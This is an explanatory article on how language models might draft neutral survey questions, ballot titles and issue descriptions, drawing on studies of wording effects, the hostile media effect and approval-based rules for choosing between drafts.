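# Language models as drafters of politically neutral wording

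## What neutral wording is and who decides

Politically neutral wording is language about a disputed public matter that does not favour any side. Pollsters need it for survey questions, election officials for ballot measures, and editors and teachers for short summaries of a dispute. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft such text in seconds and in as many versions as anyone wants. It is harder to establish whether people who disagree about the issue would accept the drafts as fair. Researchers have mostly studied this with texts of a paragraph or more, not with the single sentences used in surveys and ballots.

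A "side" here means the people who hold one of the opposing positions on an issue. It need not match a political party, since tenants who vote for different parties may well take the same position on rents. "Slant" is the degree to which readers see a text as favouring one side.

### Three kinds of text

A hypothetical city bars landlords from raising rents by more than 3% a year, and a ballot measure would end that limit.

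A polling firm might ask residents, "Do you favour or oppose ending the city's 3% limit on yearly rent increases?" The firm is trying to find out what residents already think, so it wants wording that doesn't influence their answers.

A ballot title is the short official text that names and describes a measure to voters. Some states call the shortest version the ballot label. In this case it might be "Repeals the city's limit on residential rent increases", perhaps with a summary of a few more sentences. It is meant to tell voters what a yes vote would do, and some of them will read nothing else about the measure.

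An issue description explains a political dispute without asking for an answer or a vote. One might read, "The city limits rent increases to 3% a year. Supporters of repeal argue that the limit discourages owners from building and repairing apartments. Opponents argue that without it many tenants could not afford to stay." A description can run from a few sentences to a full article, which gives the writer room to attribute each contested claim to the people who make it. An eight-word title has no room for attribution, so readers will take all of its wording as the city's own.

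### How a language model comes to write as it does

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing, and phrases common in that writing become likely in its output. If most writing about rent limits calls them "tenant protections", a draft will tend to use that term. The developers then have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and adjust the first model towards answers that score well (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Finally, the model receives standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt) and the user's request. Slant can enter at any of these points. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) note in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the training text and the ratings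 may be biased, often by accident and sometimes because somebody wanted to shape the output. They add that the process is probabilistic, so a model that is neutral on average can still produce a slanted draft on a given occasion.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

Some people call wording neutral if it does not change people's answers. This definition suits surveys, where researchers look for wording effects, which are changes in answers caused by phrasing alone. But they can only compare one wording with another, because there is no wordless version of the question to use as a baseline. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) makes a deeper objection, which is that developers could train a model until talking to it had no effect on how people intend to vote, but the model would have to hide good arguments, or lie, whenever the facts gave someone a reason to reconsider.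 Stray is writing about chatbot answers. The objection matters little for survey questions, whose purpose is not to inform, but it matters a lot for ballot titles, because a voter who has misunderstood a measure ought to change her mind on reading what it does.

Others call wording neutral if it passes a checklist: both positions appear, they get similar space, no word is loaded, and every factual claim is true. A checklist takes little effort, and a drafter can apply it before anyone else reads the text, but it catches only the problems someone thought to list. Stray points out that a writer can mislead using only true statements, by leaving out key facts, picking convenient examples or framing the rest.

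When lawyers and officials call wording neutral, they often mean that its author or the procedure behind it was neutral. Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher John Rawls, for whom neutrality may mean that the state does nothing *intended* to favour one comprehensive view of life over another. Intentions are hard to know, and a conscientious clerk can write a slanted sentence without noticing. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a consistency rule that Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality. Under this rule, users get the same answer whoever they are and wherever they live, and comparable topics get comparable treatment. They concede that an answer can satisfy the rule and still be biased, in which case everyone gets the same slant.

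Under the remaining meaning, acceptance, a text is neutral to the extent that people on opposing sides agree it is fair. Readers with a stake in the matter decide this, regardless of the author's motives or an analyst's list.

The rent measure shows that a title can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a clerk with no interest in the outcome writes "Repeals the city's limit on residential rent increases". The clerk is impartial, and the title is accurate and free of loaded words. Landlords still object that it mentions what tenants would lose and omits the reason for the repeal. When the clerk adds "to encourage new housing", tenants object, with some justification, that the city has printed a campaign promise as fact. The clerk then tries "Amends Chapter 12 of the housing code", which is true, doesn't push voters either way and may draw fewer protests than the other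 two, but doesn't tell voters what they are voting on. The measure would probably get fewer votes under the first title than under this one. A strict no-effect standard would treat that as a fault in the first title, even though the votes were lost because people learned what the measure does.

The Chapter 12 title is also a warning about acceptance, since a text can avoid complaints by containing nothing to complain about. Stray answers that people who care about accuracy and completeness will not approve a text that lacks them. That seems right where one side has noticed the gap. But if both sides share a mistake, or both prefer that voters not know something, their approval gives no protection against the error or omission.

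### Wikipedia and the ideological Turing test

The rule that neutral wording should be acceptable to opponents is older than language models. Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, wrote in the original statement of its neutral point of view policy that an article should present ideas and facts so that "both supporters and opponents can agree". Even this first version limited whose agreement counted. Wales aimed for writing agreeable to "essentially rational people who may differ on particular points", and set aside ideologues who would accept only a forceful statement of their own view.

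The editors who expanded the policy turned this into a method. Writers describe a dispute without taking part in it. They convert an opinion into a fact by attributing it, so "God exists" becomes "most Americans believe that God exists." They do not look for a midpoint, because an intermediate view is also a view. They practise "writing for the enemy", stating the best published arguments of people they disagree with as sympathetically as they can. The order of the material also matters, because rebutting a position line by line makes it look worse than gathering the objections in a separate place.

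The editors also said that whether all the major participants in a dispute can agree that a text presents their views sympathetically, and as fully as the context allows, is an empirical question, not a philosophical one. This makes neutrality testable. Their own evidence was thin. They pointed to academics and journalists who write such texts every day, and to Wikipedia's abortion article, where advocates had been exchanging barbed comments in early 2001 until editors replaced the quarrel with a long account of each position. We have only the editors' word that the two camps were content with the result. Attribution and sympathetic restatement also take space, and a ballot title is too short for most of the method.

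People have disputed who counts as a participant ever since. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Sanger argues that Wikipedia has abandoned the rule he helped to draft. His January 2002 version forbade articles to "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". The current one requires them to represent the significant views that reliable sources have published. Sanger argues that the words "significant" and "reliable" let an academic and secular establishment decide in advance which sides exist. He slightly overstates the contrast, because the early policy already told writers not to give a small minority's view as much attention as a popular one, and to weight views by their following "among experts on the subject, or among the concerned parties". Those two groups can differ enormously, and the policy did not specify which to use. Anyone who asks the sides for approval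 has to make the same choice. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and thinks a practical test can handle perhaps three to five groups.

A second precursor of the acceptance standard is the "ideological Turing test", which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed on Econlib in 2011. A person passes by stating an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its own proponents do. The name comes from the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Caplan was responding to another economist, Paul Krugman, who had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot explain what liberals think. To test this claim, Caplan, a libertarian, would join a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who hold doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question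 all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as the judges.

In Caplan's test, as in Wikipedia's rule, the people who hold a view decide whether someone has stated it properly. Caplan's version also has the advantage that the judges do not know which speaker is the impostor, so they cannot mark him down for belonging to the other camp. But it tests a person arguing one position at a time. A neutral text has to satisfy both sides at once with the same words, and each will see the space given to the other.

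Stray draws on both ideas and asks readers whether a text fairly represents their view alongside other views, instead of whether it is the text they want. From their answers he derives a rule for choosing between drafts, maximum equal approval, which *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines formally.

### Why neutrality comes in degrees

Fisher and colleagues define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that nobody can fully achieve it. Any treatment of a political topic involves some position. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. The political spectrum has no neutral point, since moderate views are political positions too. Silence is not neutral either, because inaction tends to favour whoever is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that an attempt at neutrality had succeeded,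 because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. They add that training text, human ratings and chance create technical problems.

Parts of this argument prove less than the paper's title suggests. A survey question about rent limits only has to be fair between people who want to keep the limits and people who want to end them, not between supporters and opponents of tolerance. Sanger, who agrees with Fisher and colleagues about little else, points out that a text is neutral relative to a range of opinions. An encyclopedia of American politics can take a constitutional right to own firearms for granted and discuss only how far the law may restrict it, but the same sentences would look badly biased in an encyclopedia of British politics. Fisher and colleagues themselves concede, in an earlier version of their paper, that neutrality in justifying political principles may be possible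 for people who accept the values underlying that neutrality.

"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible" takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz the claim that neutrality is a matter of degree, and lists eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer: refusing, giving a related reply that avoids the question, presenting all reasonable viewpoints ("reasonable pluralism"), or labelling the answer as biased. Three apply to a whole system: treating all users alike, mirroring each user's own politics, or publishing the system's biases. The eighth is a market of many systems with different biases.

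Few of these approaches help someone drafting a ballot title. The city cannot refuse to have a title, and it can hardly print a slanted one with a label admitting the slant. Fisher and colleagues illustrate the risk of avoidance with school budgets. If someone asks what share schools *should* get and the answer states the share they get now, some readers will take that figure as an endorsement. Reasonable pluralism fits best, but Fisher and colleagues warn that it makes texts long and can make weak positions seem more credible than they are.

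Fisher and colleagues' list of approaches to neutrality omits acceptance by both sides, which belongs there because it avoids several of the obstacles they describe. It requires readers from each camp but no neutral point on the spectrum, and it does not depend on the author's intentions. It also comes in degrees, so a drafter can compare two imperfect versions and keep the better one. Finally, it tests whether the people whose view a text presents would recognise it, which reasonable pluralism leaves open. In early 2025 Fisher and colleagues sent models 3,000 prompts asking for political opinions and had one of the models, GPT-4o, label the answers. GPT-4o labelled 99.3% of its own answers as pluralist and about 21% of those from the Chinese model R1 as taking a side. Two human annotators who checked a small sample of the labels reached 75% agreement. Even perfect labels would have shown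 only that an answer included several viewpoints, not whether the people who hold them would recognise them.

### The hostile media effect

There is a limit to how widely wording will be accepted as neutral, and the classic evidence is an experiment on television news. In September 1982 militiamen massacred civilians in the Sabra and Chatilla refugee camps in Beirut, and much of the American networks' coverage dealt with Israel's responsibility. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), the psychologists Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students six segments of that coverage, totalling 36 minutes. Sixty-eight students had described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. Most watched in small groups that included all three kinds of viewer, so everyone saw the same thing, and then they filled in a questionnaire.

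| Average response | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that seemed favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that seemed unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers expected to turn more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each camp thought the programmes favoured the other. Vallone and colleagues found two mechanisms. First, the camps judged fairness by different standards. If two people are convinced that the truth lies almost entirely on opposite sides, both will find a mixed account unfair, even if they agree on how mixed it is. Second, the camps perceived the content differently, and gave different reports of what had been on the screen (second and third rows of the table). The gap in perceived bias remained after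 the researchers adjusted statistically for those different perceptions, so neither mechanism accounts for the whole effect.

Vallone and colleagues advise against using the neutral students' ratings to settle which side was right. On average, those ratings were closer to the pro-Israeli students' on every measure, but the neutrals who saw bias against Israel were the ones who knew least about the conflict. The better-informed neutrals came out about midway between the two camps. A drafter who asks uninvolved readers to judge whether wording is neutral could run into the same problem.

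Moving a text's wording towards one side's idea of the truth moves it away from the other's, so the approval both sides can give together will usually be lower than what a one-sided text gets from its own side. Among partisans on both sides, those who rated themselves more knowledgeable saw more bias, and they are presumably the readers most likely to complain. Stray guesses that the best possible answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win approval from only 20% of each side. His question about fair representation "among others" is gentler than asking whether a programme was biased, so it may reduce the conflict between the two sides' standards. It is less likely to help when readers remember the same text differently.

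The limit on how many partisans will accept a text as fair varies. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had been fair. Of those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it worked against their own candidate. In follow-up studies after the election, Carter and Reagan supporters rated particular articles and did not generally find them hostile, but by then few of them felt strongly about either man. Reactions to the wording of an ordinary local measure may be closer to these than to the reactions to coverage of Beirut.

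All of that concerns news reports, and there is little evidence on surveys. *Your Survey is Biased* (Mayer 2019) reports how 300 local officials and staff in Colorado and Utah answered the question "Do you feel this survey is biased in any way?" at the end of a questionnaire on energy and local economic development. Of these, 4.5% chose "definitely yes" and 31.9% "probably yes". Only about 14% of the people Mayer approached completed the survey, and the question covered the whole questionnaire, so the figures are weak evidence about any single item. Sixty-eight people explained their answer, and a few of the explanations fit the Beirut pattern. One official wrote that universities are run by leftists, while five respondents thought the survey favoured fossil fuels. But 40% of the 68 complained that the answer choices left out what they wanted to say, that they could not pick more than one,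 or that they had no space to explain. Better answer choices would address much of that complaint, but not the official's distrust of universities.

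## How much wording changes answers and votes

The officials who criticised Mayer's questionnaire had noticed faults in it, but wording can also change the answers of people who notice nothing. Pollsters measure such effects with split-ballot experiments, in which randomly chosen halves of a sample get different wordings of one question.

### Running a split-ballot experiment

Suppose a pollster wants to know how much the phrasing of the rent question matters. She writes version A, which asks whether residents favour "ending the city's 3% limit on yearly rent increases", and version B, which asks whether they favour "letting landlords set their own rents". She keeps everything else the same, including the answer choices and the preceding questions, and lets chance decide who gets which version. Kathy Frankovic, a former director of surveys at CBS News, describes several ways to do this (Frankovic,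 in *Forbid Or Allow?*). Interviewers can alternate the versions, flip a coin or go by the last digit of a phone number, or a computer can assign them. Each group should then contain about the same mix of tenants, landlords and people who don't care, so any difference in the answers comes from the wording or from luck.

The wording effect is the share of people who give an answer under one version minus the share who give it under the other. If 45% of 500 people favour repeal under version A and 52% of another 500 favour it under version B, the effect is 7 percentage points. To see how much of that could be luck, the pollster calculates the standard error of the difference:

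SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each half. The result is about 3.2 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 6 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,800 people per version.

Someone drafting for two sides also needs to know whether a phrase affects them differently. To find out, she can subtract the effect among landlords from the effect among tenants. If the two groups are equal in size, the margin of error on that difference is twice as wide as the margin on the overall effect, and she needs four times as many people to make the two margins equal.

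### Loaded words in survey questions

Donald Rugg published the classic example in 1941. Half of a sample was asked whether the United States should "allow public speeches against democracy", and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Seventy-five percent would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them, a gap of 21 points, although forbidding a speech is the same as not allowing it. Rugg thought that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent, according to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*. Frankovic offers two other explanations: "allow" may suggest approval as well as permission, and people without strong opinions may not want to endorse either verb.

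The choice of verb may also affect how people respond to a campaign. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments in which 655 participants read arguments for and against things like genetically modified organisms, euthanasia and barbecues in public places. People considering whether to forbid something moved further from their initial opinion than people considering whether to allow it. This matters for referendums, where officials can often choose the verb. In California's 2026 dispute over Proposition 39, for example, the attorney general changed wording that said the measure "establishes" identification requirements to say that it "prohibits" voting without identification.

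Rugg's result has held up in some tests but not in others. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, cite 36 replications in ten countries and seven languages that found the same effect, though with convenience samples. Frankovic reports two tests from the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. On marriage between black and white people, 32% would not allow it and 19% would forbid it. On a speech by an admitted communist, the figures were nearly equal, at 35% and 34%. The effect of "forbid" therefore seems to depend on what the law would forbid.

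A word can also be loaded in one country and not in another. In 1974 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some Americans whether someone who opposed all churches and religion should be "allowed to speak" in their community, and asked others whether that person should be "allowed the freedom to speak". The second wording raised support from 65.8% to 71.7%, although the extra words added no information. Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment with probability samples totalling 23,370 people in 11 countries. They found the effect again in the United States, and also in Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in Britain, France or the four Nordic countries in the study.

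Silber and colleagues argue that "freedom" helps only where people prize it and hear about it often. They checked this against survey data on values and, because those data did not cover every country, against the words of national anthems. Eleven countries is a small sample for such a test, and an anthem is a crude measure of what people care about. But whatever the explanation, the results are useful to a drafter because they show that a Danish pollster cannot assume a word is loaded just because Americans react to it.

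The largest well-known effect involves poverty. The General Social Survey asks some people whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". In a 1989 article on the mid-1980s surveys, Kenneth Rasinski found that roughly a quarter or less said "too little" about welfare, compared with nearly two-thirds about assistance to the poor. Later rounds also show a large gap. Some of it may arise because the two groups were answering somewhat different questions, rather than because "welfare" is an unpopular word. "Welfare" can bring to mind cash payments, while "assistance to the poor" might include food banks and shelters.

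In a 2011 article, Jonathon Schuldt and his co-authors reported asking Americans whether "global warming" or "climate change" had been happening. The choice of term affected Republicans' answers but not Democrats'. Among Republicans, 44.0% said yes to global warming and 60.2% to climate change, compared with 86.9% and 86.4% of Democrats. The gap between the parties was 43 points with "global warming" and 26 with "climate change". As with welfare, the literal meaning changed along with the label, because one version described temperatures as "going up" and the other as "changing". A Republican who believed that temperatures fluctuate without rising could have answered the two versions differently without being swayed by the label.

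These studies became famous because their effects were large. Frankovic calls double-digit differences the exception. CBS News and The New York Times regularly run such experiments, and in one of them, "Hillary Clinton" and "Hillary Rodham Clinton" produced the same results. Effects can also fade. Early in the Iraq war, more Americans said it had been worth the cost if the question mentioned "removing Saddam Hussein from power" than if it mentioned "the result of the war", but in later polls the difference was small or absent.

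### Ballot titles and votes

Voters often know very little about a ballot measure when they vote on it. In surveys of Arkansas voters shortly before the 2014 and 2016 elections, only about one in four knew of any measure on the coming ballot, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Ballot measures* (2022). For the rest, the title and summary may be their only information.

Hastings and Cann (2014), in *Ballot Titles and Voter Decision Making on Ballot Questions*, gave 828 people the same question on same-sex marriage under one of two titles. About 39% voted yes under "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", and slightly more than 50% did under "Protect Marriage". Few people switched sides. Most of the change came from people who voted under one title and abstained under the other. The title had a pronounced effect on people without any college education and little or no effect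 on people with a college education.

The political scientists Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan asked how much of such an effect remains once voters know who supports a measure. In the summer of 2010 they ran an experiment with 6,101 members of a national online panel. They varied both the ballot language and the endorsements for two real measures, as Braidwood explains in *You Want To Spend My Money How?* (2016). The measures were California's Proposition 8, which banned recognition of same-sex marriage, and Colorado's Amendment 7, which would have repealed a ban on public funding of abortion.

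Each participant read one of two descriptions of each measure, chosen at random and separately for each measure. For the marriage measure, Burnett and Kogan used an earlier official wording and the one from the 2008 ballot. The originals gave different estimates of the cost to government, so the researchers put "no fiscal impact" in both to keep cost from influencing the result. For the abortion measure, they adapted one of the descriptions from a measure in Washington State. They also randomly chose which participants saw endorsements from prominent interest groups, so they could calculate the wording effect separately for people who had and had not seen endorsements.

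The descriptions changed votes on both measures, although most people already have views on marriage and abortion. Lucas (2026) reports in *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*, written for the conservative Daily Signal, that Burnett later said he and Kogan had picked issues that were "sticky for most voters". But endorsements greatly reduced the effect of the wording. Voters who see that a familiar group backs a measure have less need to work out its effects from the title. Few voters will look beyond the title and endorsements. In a smaller follow-up in 2012, only 6% of participants clicked on a prominent link to the measure's full text that Burnett and Kogan had put under the summary.

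If endorsements can weaken the effect of wording in an experiment, a heavy campaign should weaken it more. Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015) tested this with real votes in *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*. Before California's 2010 election, opponents went to court over the ballot language of two propositions, and Fresno County ended up using the old wording. The wording mattered for the proposition that had received little attention, but made no significant difference for the one with a heavy campaign. Fresno's voters are not a random sample of Californians, so this is weaker evidence than a split ballot would give, but it is consistent with Burnett and Kogan's result.

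California's Proposition 58 of 2016 restored bilingual education by repealing the core of Proposition 227, a 1998 law that required schools to teach most children in English after a year. Proposition 58 faced almost no opposing campaign, and the "no" side raised no money. The official label began with the words "English proficiency" and did not mention the repeal. In *Politics and the English Language in California*, Citrin, Levy and Wong gave some registered voters this label and others a description that mentioned the repeal. Some of the second group also read one economic argument from each side.

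| Would vote for Proposition 58 (September 2016) | All | White voters | Latino voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official label | 68% | 70% | 68% |
| Description as a repeal | 30% | 25% | 41% |
| Description as a repeal, with arguments | 38% | 32% | 52% |

White and Latino voters supported the measure about equally under the label. Support was 45 points lower among white voters and 27 points lower among Latino voters under the plain repeal description. In October, after the one-sided campaign had continued, 69% supported the measure under the label and 46% under the description with arguments. The measure passed with 74% of the vote.

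Omitting a fact had a similar effect in Pennsylvania. In September 2016 the Franklin & Marshall College Poll tested three versions of a question about raising the retirement age for judges. Yost, in *Ballot Initiatives*, reports that 64% of registered voters said yes to the version on the November ballot, 45% to an earlier official version and 37% to one the pollsters wrote in everyday language. He thinks the main reason is that the November version left out the current retirement age, so people who didn't know it could not tell that the measure would raise it. The measure passed by only 51% to 49%. Yost attributes the narrower result to heavy news coverage of the wording and the court case about it. That fits with Fresno, though opinion could have moved between September and November for other reasons.

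Wording can have a large effect even when it leaves nothing out. In an online experiment with 502 eligible voters, Rossier (2021), in *Voter experience and ballot language framing effects*, described a tax increase for schools as either "one cent per dollar" or "a 22 percent increase". Sixty percent supported the tax under the first wording, compared with a third under the second. Both descriptions can be true of the same tax, since a rise from 4.5 to 5.5 cents on the dollar is an increase of one cent, or 22%. Rossier's results for another measure were inconclusive.

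Naming the purpose of a tax can also raise support for it. Braidwood tested a $1.75 monthly increase in waste collection fees, with or without a statement that the money would pay for running and maintaining the disposal system. He kept both versions to 53 words so that length could not explain the result. Across his experiments, he found that more specific language raised support. The city can guarantee such a statement, unlike the clerk's "to encourage new housing".

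### Short summaries written by a language model

People increasingly read about political and scientific disputes in text written by models, such as the summaries above search results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a slanted summary changes opinions. The researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones, in random order. A control group of 396 people saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote each summary from the same twelve results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

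Participants then rated the subject on scales of one to six, such as harmful to beneficial. Compared with the control group, people who saw a benefit summary rated it 0.38 points more favourably, and people who saw a harm summary rated it 0.40 points less favourably. Both shifts are about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest for an individual but noticeable across a large population. Only the harm summaries had a clear effect on what people intended to do and which policies they supported, of about a third of a point each.

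Harm summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes about a quarter of a point more than the same summaries in the middle, but position had no significant effect on intentions or policy views. The benefit summaries were more persuasive to people who knew less about the topic.

The summaries contained only information from the twelve results, so Xu and colleagues changed opinions through selection and emphasis alone. Readers trusted the benefit and harm summaries about equally, so a drafter could not have used their trust to tell which way a text leaned. The experiment measured how much a model can move people when told to be one-sided. Nobody read a balanced summary, so it is unknown how much an even-handed one of the same length would move them. The topics were also about health, where party loyalty may matter less than it does on taxes or abortion.

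### Why no experiment can find the neutral wording

Rugg found that 54% of respondents opposed speeches against democracy when the question used "forbid" and 75% did when it used "not allow", but could not show which figure was the true level of opposition, because nobody can ask the question without choosing a verb. Hastings and Cann make the same point about ballots, conceding that no title "truly has no frame" (quoted in The Journalist's Resource's *State ballot questions and the power of wording*).

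Averaging doesn't solve this, because the average depends on which wordings the researcher happened to try. In Pennsylvania, the average of the two official versions is 54.5% in favour. Including the everyday version lowers it to below 49%.

Two wordings that get the same answers may still both be biased. In 1989, Americans were equally likely to oppose a communist's speech whether the question said "forbid" or "not allow". But both questions called the speaker an "admitted communist", and "admitted" suggests something to be ashamed of. If that word swayed answers, it did so in both halves of the sample, so comparing them could not reveal the effect.

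The same question can get different answers depending on what people were asked before it. Silber and colleagues describe a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans would let communist reporters work in the United States, but 73% would after first considering whether a communist country should admit American reporters. Later researchers repeated the experiment in 36 samples and found a significant effect in only about a third of them, though the effect was clear in the combined data.

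Citrin and colleagues treat responses to their repeal description roughly as what fully informed voters would say, and use them as evidence that many voters supported Proposition 58 without knowing what it did. They make a strong case that voters had missed the repeal, but this doesn't show that 30% was the neutral level of support. The description began with a law that voters had already approved, and left out the label's assurance that schools would still have to teach children English. A supporter could fairly object to both choices. Support rose to 38% when the description came with arguments, but the rise can't be attributed to the arguments alone, because the researchers had also changed the statement that the measure "would allow" native-language classes to "could allow".

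The repeal description is still better than the official label in one respect, because it tells voters that the measure undoes an existing law, which they ought to know. That is a judgement about what voters need to be told. The percentages show how much the fact matters to voters, but a drafter would have reason to include it even without that evidence.

Xu and colleagues' control group looks more like a true baseline because its members read no summary, but they did read twelve search results, and the researchers had chosen equal numbers on benefits and harms. A reader who thinks the risks of raw milk are much better established than its benefits would say that this selection already favours raw milk. With two results on benefits and six on harms, the control group's ratings would probably have been lower, and the benefit and harm summaries would have seemed to move people by different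 amounts.

Elections do not provide a baseline either, because each voter gets only one official wording. Burnett told Lucas that no one can know for certain how a title affects a real result without "a simulated Florida where we can run two elections". Fresno accidentally came close to running two elections, but even a perfect comparison there, with voters assigned at random, would only have shown that the old and new wordings produced different votes.

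### What a drafter can still learn

A drafter can find out which terms are loaded, for whom and by how much, if she changes one thing at a time. Schuman and Presser added only the words "the freedom", so they knew what had caused the 5.9-point difference. Citrin and colleagues replaced the whole text, so they could not test their plausible suspicion that "English proficiency" won over many white voters. To do so, they would have needed a version of the label without those two words. For the rent measure, a drafter might compare "limit", "cap" and "protection" while keeping the rest of the title fixed. A language model can write dozens of variants quickly, so the main expense is recruiting enough people to answer them.

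Separate results for each side then show which groups the wording affects. If "protection" lowers support for repeal among undecided residents but has no effect on committed tenants or landlords, a survey of activists would miss the problem. If it affects only landlords, the drafter knows to take their objection seriously, but she still has to find out whether they are reacting to the word's tone or to a real difference in meaning. She should check this before replacing a term because, as the climate question shows, a substitute may bring the two parties' answers closer together by changing the subject of the question.

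A drafter can use the size of an effect to decide how much effort a term deserves. A two-point shift would have been enough to reverse the Pennsylvania result, but it would hardly matter to a pollster reporting that three-quarters of residents want lower rents. Economists studying elections in San Diego County estimated that moving measures from the bottom of the ballot to the top would have reduced "no" votes by 3.2 points on average, The Journalist's Resource reports. If a title's wording shifts votes by less than that, it may distort the result less than the measure's position on the ballot does.

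If two terms get the same answers from both sides, the drafter can choose between them on other grounds, such as clarity or which one the sides prefer. If the answers differ, she has found a term to replace or explain. A word that was loaded in an old or foreign study should be tested again on the people who will read the new text. "Freedom" had no detectable effect in Denmark, and "removing Saddam Hussein" lost most of its effect within a few years.

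## Choosing a measure of acceptance by both sides

Split-ballot experiments show which words change people's answers, but not which drafts both sides would accept as fair. To find that out, a drafter has to ask people on each side to rate the drafts, then use a rule to choose one based on the ratings. Rules that seem sensible can lead to different choices from the same ratings.

### Approval scores and maximum equal approval

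Suppose the city wants a short issue description for the rent measure and asks residents how much they agree with "I approve of this text". The five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The approval score s₁ is the average among residents who want to keep the rent limit, and s₂ is the average among those who want to end it.

Two texts can have the same average approval on one side even if one of them divides that side much more sharply. If 60% of a side strongly approve of a text and 40% strongly disapprove, the score is 0.60. The score is also 0.60 if 60% are undecided and 40% mildly approve. A city that expects a lawsuit over its wording should care about the difference. The share of people who approve, which *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* allows as an alternative to the average, would distinguish the two cases (60% against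 40%).

Stray and his co-authors define maximum equal approval in two steps. The drafter first discards every draft that another draft beats, meaning that the other one scores at least as well with both sides and better with at least one. The drafts that remain form the Pareto frontier. From these she takes the one whose scores are closest to equal:

y* = the draft y on the Pareto frontier with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

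The discarding has to come first, because a text that everybody hates equally has no gap either.

In theory there is usually exactly one such draft, with a gap of zero. On a chart of every possible draft, with s₁ on the horizontal axis and s₂ on the vertical, the frontier always slopes downwards because any gain with one side lowers approval from the other. It can therefore cross the diagonal s₁ = s₂ at most once. For example, a draft that scores 0.55 with both sides cannot be on the frontier if another scores 0.60 with both. The frontier must cross the diagonal if it has no breaks and its two ends lie on opposite sides of the diagonal.

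*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* describes these conditions as mild, but its condition on the ends of the frontier is slightly too weak. It requires only that some texts score higher with side 1 and others with side 2. Texts well below the frontier could satisfy that even if the frontier never reaches the diagonal, where both sides' scores are equal. This could happen if one side distrusts the source so much that even its favourite draft scores higher with its opponents. The rule then selects the distrustful side's favourite.

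Stray and his co-authors expect the frontier to have no breaks because a writer can vary a text in endless small ways, each of which might shift approval slightly. That is plausible for the answers they tested, which were a paragraph or longer. An eight-word ballot title has far fewer variants, and replacing "limit" with "protection" might change both scores a lot. A clerk drafting titles will probably find no draft with exactly equal scores, which makes the choice of rule more important.

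### Comparing the rules on four drafts

Here are invented scores for four drafts of the rent description.

| Draft (invented scores) | Keep the limit (s₁) | End the limit (s₂) | Gap | Lower score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1.22 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 1.28 |

A drafter who looks only for the smallest gap will pick C, although both sides prefer B. Maximum equal approval leads to B instead, as does the highest minimum, which means choosing the draft whose lower score is highest. The highest sum leads to D. It also ranks A above B, even though residents who want to end the limit give A only 0.45, because enthusiasm on one side can make up for disapproval on the other.

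A fixed threshold accepts any draft that reaches a set level of approval with each side. At 0.5, drafts B, C and D all pass, and the city can choose the clearest. At 0.6 only B passes, and at 0.65 none do. A threshold is useful as a minimum standard, but any particular number is hard to justify, and the city has to print a title even when the dispute is so bitter that every draft fails. Maximum equal approval still identifies a fairest answer in such cases, which *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025) counts as an advantage.

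B wins under both maximum equal approval and the highest minimum, but the choice between B and D is closer than that suggests. Moving from B to D lowers approval by 0.02 among residents who want to end the limit and raises it by 0.08 on the other side, and many reasonable people would accept that trade. In a survey of a few hundred people, a difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance, so a drafter might treat the two drafts as tied among residents who want to end the limit, in which case D would be the better choice.

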